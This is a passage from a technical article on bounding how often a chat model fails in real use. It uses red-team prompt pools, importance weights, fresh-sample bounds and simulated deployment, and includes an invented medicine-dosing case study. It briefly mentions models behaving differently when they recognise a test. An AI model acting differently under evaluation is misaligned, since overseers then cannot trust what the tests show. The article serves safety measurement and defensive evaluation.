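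Even an exact weight applies only to the natural distribution we chose. If that distribution is ordinary use, a prompt's tiny weight doesn't measure how often attackers will send it. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the red team had.

### An upper bound from fresh natural prompts

We can bound the natural frequency of prompts like the red team's without using weights. First, we define a region of prompts that covers the whole pool, for example with a fixed classifier that recognises requests for medicine doses inside a fictional scene. Then we draw $n$ fresh natural prompts and count how many fall in the region.

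If the region's natural probability is $P$, the chance that none of the $n$ prompts falls in it is $(1-P)^n$. This drops to 5% when $P$ is about $3/n$. A count of zero therefore gives an upper bound on $P$ of about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.00003 for 100,000 prompts. If a few prompts fall in the region, an exact binomial interval gives the bound, which is about $6.3/n$ for a count of two.

We have to fix the region before looking at the fresh prompts, since otherwise we could shrink it until it contained none of them. It should also be broad enough to include new prompts from the same search. A region containing only the exact strings in the pool would almost certainly contain no fresh prompts, so it would be useless. The categories that Rahn and colleagues search for are a good example to follow, because they describe kinds of user query in plain language and are general enough to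 occur in real use. We can check the region's breadth by running the search again and measuring what share of the new failures falls inside it.

The main advantage of this bound is that it doesn't require running the target model. Scanning ten million logged prompts with a small classifier takes little compute, and finding none in the region would give a bound of 0.3 per million. The bound also applies to the next model, as long as natural use hasn't changed.

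However, the bound does not cover failures outside the region. In the three-kinds example, suppose the region includes the optimised strings and the role-play but not the ordinary question. The region's natural probability is then 0.000011, so there is a 33% chance that none of 100,000 fresh prompts falls in it. If none does, the resulting bound of 0.00003 is correct for the region, but the true failure rate is 0.000111.

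### What zero failures can show

If we can run the model on the fresh prompts, counting failures gives a bound on the failure rate that includes failures outside the region. Kaur calculates how informative such a result is. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of independent trials.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
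| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model fails on none of them, that is good evidence that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

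Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change our beliefs, using the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n,$$

where $p_u$ is an unacceptable failure rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one. With 520 trials, $p_u = 0.001$ and $p_s = 0.0005$, the ratio is 0.77. If we thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, the probability of the unacceptable one falls only from 50% to 44%. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the unacceptable rate is below about 14 per million. Kaur assumes that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. Comparing with a rate of zero would only halve the number of trials needed, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this choice.

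These calculations require independent trials, so Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, however many prompts it includes. Related prompts in a fixed set need a smaller correction. For groups of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's approximation divides the sample size by 1.9.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution we sampled. As Kaur argues, the failures could all lie in a set of prompts that the test almost never produces but that makes up most of natural use. A clean test would then be likely even though the model usually fails in deployment. To infer the failure rate in natural use from the test results, we need an assumption that links the two distributions. Density ratios provide such a link, but if they fail the known-answer test, we can't draw any quantitative conclusion about natural use from a clean red-team run.

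### A lower bound from log weights

When the weights are accurate but very uneven, averaging their logarithms gives a stable lower bound. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for a failure-only pool

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_q[w] \ge \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_q[\ln w]\right).$$

In the three-kinds example, the average log weight is

$$0.90\times(-13.71) + 0.09\times(-9.10) + 0.01\times(-4.61) \approx -13.2,$$

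which gives a floor of 0.0000018. The true rate of 0.000111 is 60 times higher, a gap of 4.1 nats. *Fitting Large Nonlinear Mixed Effects Models Using Variational Expectation Maximization* derives the same inequality for a different problem and shows that the gap is a KL divergence. The 2026 derivation translates here into the divergence from the pool to natural failures.

The floor is low but varies little between pools. With 100 prompts, its standard error is about 0.16 nats, or 17%. If the pool misses the ordinary question, the floor only falls to 0.0000017, while the plain estimate drops to a tenth of the true value.

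We can raise the floor by averaging the weights within groups before taking logarithms. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) describes the bound for groups of any size. In the example, groups of 10 raise the floor to 0.0000094 and groups of 100 raise it to about 0.000058. But larger groups make the result less stable, because it depends more on rare prompts with large weights. If the whole pool is one group, the result is the plain estimate.

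Leaving out prompts that users almost never send can also raise the floor. Without the optimised strings, the remaining prompts make up 10% of the pool. Multiplying their floor by 0.1 gives 0.000017, nearly ten times the original floor. The new floor is valid because the omitted prompts could only have added to the failure rate, but we should choose what to leave out before seeing the weights.

A lower bound is reliable only if the weights are right. When a penalty shrinks the log ratios towards zero, the weights become too large, and the supposed lower bound can exceed the true failure rate. A pipeline that fails the known-answer test because of a density chasm therefore shouldn't be used for a lower bound either.

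Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, uses the propensity bound (PRBO) for a related problem. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a description in ordinary language. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Schwettmann explains that the lab calculates it by sampling from a separate proposal model. A search for rare behaviours gets very little feedback, so the bound provides a smoother reward to train on. The bound concerns the responses to a prompt, so estimating a natural failure rate would still require knowing how often users send that prompt.

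### Counting failures in simulated deployment

Direct sampling avoids density ratios. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an earlier model, remove the last response from each, and generate a new one with the model they want to test. An automated grader then counts the failures. Because the conversations come from real users, the share of new responses that fail is an estimate of the natural rate and needs no reweighting.

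When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all the conventional tests. This similarity to real traffic also reduces the risk of measuring behaviour that appears only during testing.

OpenAI puts the resolution limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A new kind of failure has to be more common than that to be found. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 production conversations should reveal any new kind that occurs more than about 29 times per million turns. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

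Direct counting can bound lower failure rates when only a recognisable part of natural use can cause the failure. If dosing questions make up 0.5% of messages, running the model on 100,000 of them covers as many dosing questions as 20 million random messages would. If the model failed on none of them, the bound for failures on dosing questions would be 0.15 per million messages of all kinds. The prompts are natural ones from within the topic, so there is no adversarial selection to correct, as there is when red-team prompts are weighted by topic. Failures in messages that the topic filter misses still need a separate bound.

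If failures are too rare even for this, an alternative is to draw new prompts level by level, but that method estimates the failure rate under a model of natural prompts rather than real ones.

### An invented case, from data to verdict

In this invented example, a company wants to know how often its chat assistant recommends a dangerously high dose of medicine. It defines natural use as the first message of every English conversation in September, excluding API traffic, and has a log of 10 million such messages. Its red team ran eight independent searches and kept 100 failing prompts from each. Nobody recorded the unsuccessful attempts, so the 800 prompts are a failure-only pool.

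The team trains a classifier to distinguish the pool from 20,000 logged messages, correcting for the unequal set sizes. Its AUC on held-out search runs is 0.998. An AUC this high doesn't by itself rule out reweighting, because most natural messages are harmless. The team therefore estimates the failure rate in five ways.

| Method | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| Classifier with the original penalty | 12 |
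| Penalty ten times stronger | 240 |
| Penalty ten times weaker | 0.7 |
| Paraphrasing ladder | 30 |
| Masking ladder | 0.9 |

The highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest. With the original penalty, one prompt has 52% of the total weight, the ESS is 3.1, and $\hat k$ is 1.2.

For the known-answer test, the team chooses a more common failure, in which the assistant gives a dose without asking what other medicines the person takes. This happens for 84 of 20,000 separate natural messages, or 4,200 per million. The team runs the same searches for this failure and applies the original pipeline to the new pool, which gives an estimate of 95 per million, 44 times too low.

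The team therefore can't publish any of the five estimates. It can't use the average log weight as a floor either, because the test showed that the weights themselves are unreliable.

Next, the team defines a region of prompts that ask for a dose inside a fictional scene or while claiming a medical qualification. A fixed classifier places all 800 pool prompts in the region, along with 97 of 100 failures from a ninth search. Of one million previously unused logged messages, two fall in the region. Prompts like the red team's therefore occur fewer than 6.3 times per million natural messages, with 95% confidence.

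To cover other failures, the team runs the assistant on 100,000 random messages from the unused part of the log and finds no dangerous doses. This gives an upper bound of 30 per million for the overall failure rate, assuming the judge missed no dangerous doses.

A topic filter then identifies dosing questions, which make up 0.5% of the log. The team runs the assistant on 40,000 of them and finds three dangerous doses, which a pharmacist confirms. Multiplying 3/40,000 by 0.005 gives a rate of about 0.4 dangerous doses per million messages, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.1. All three came from ordinary questions that used an unusual unit of measurement, which the red team had never tried.

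The company can report a rate of about 0.4 per million for failures on dosing questions that its filter recognises, and an upper bound of 30 per million for all failures. It should also say that reweighting failed its test. The original estimate of 12 per million was about 30 times the rate found on dosing questions, though it would have looked plausible.

At five million conversations a day, the measured rate means about two dangerous doses daily, and the overall bound allows up to 150. The company should fix the unit problem now. It can't yet claim that two a day is the total, so it also needs to check how many dosing questions its filter misses and run the assistant on more messages outside the filter.
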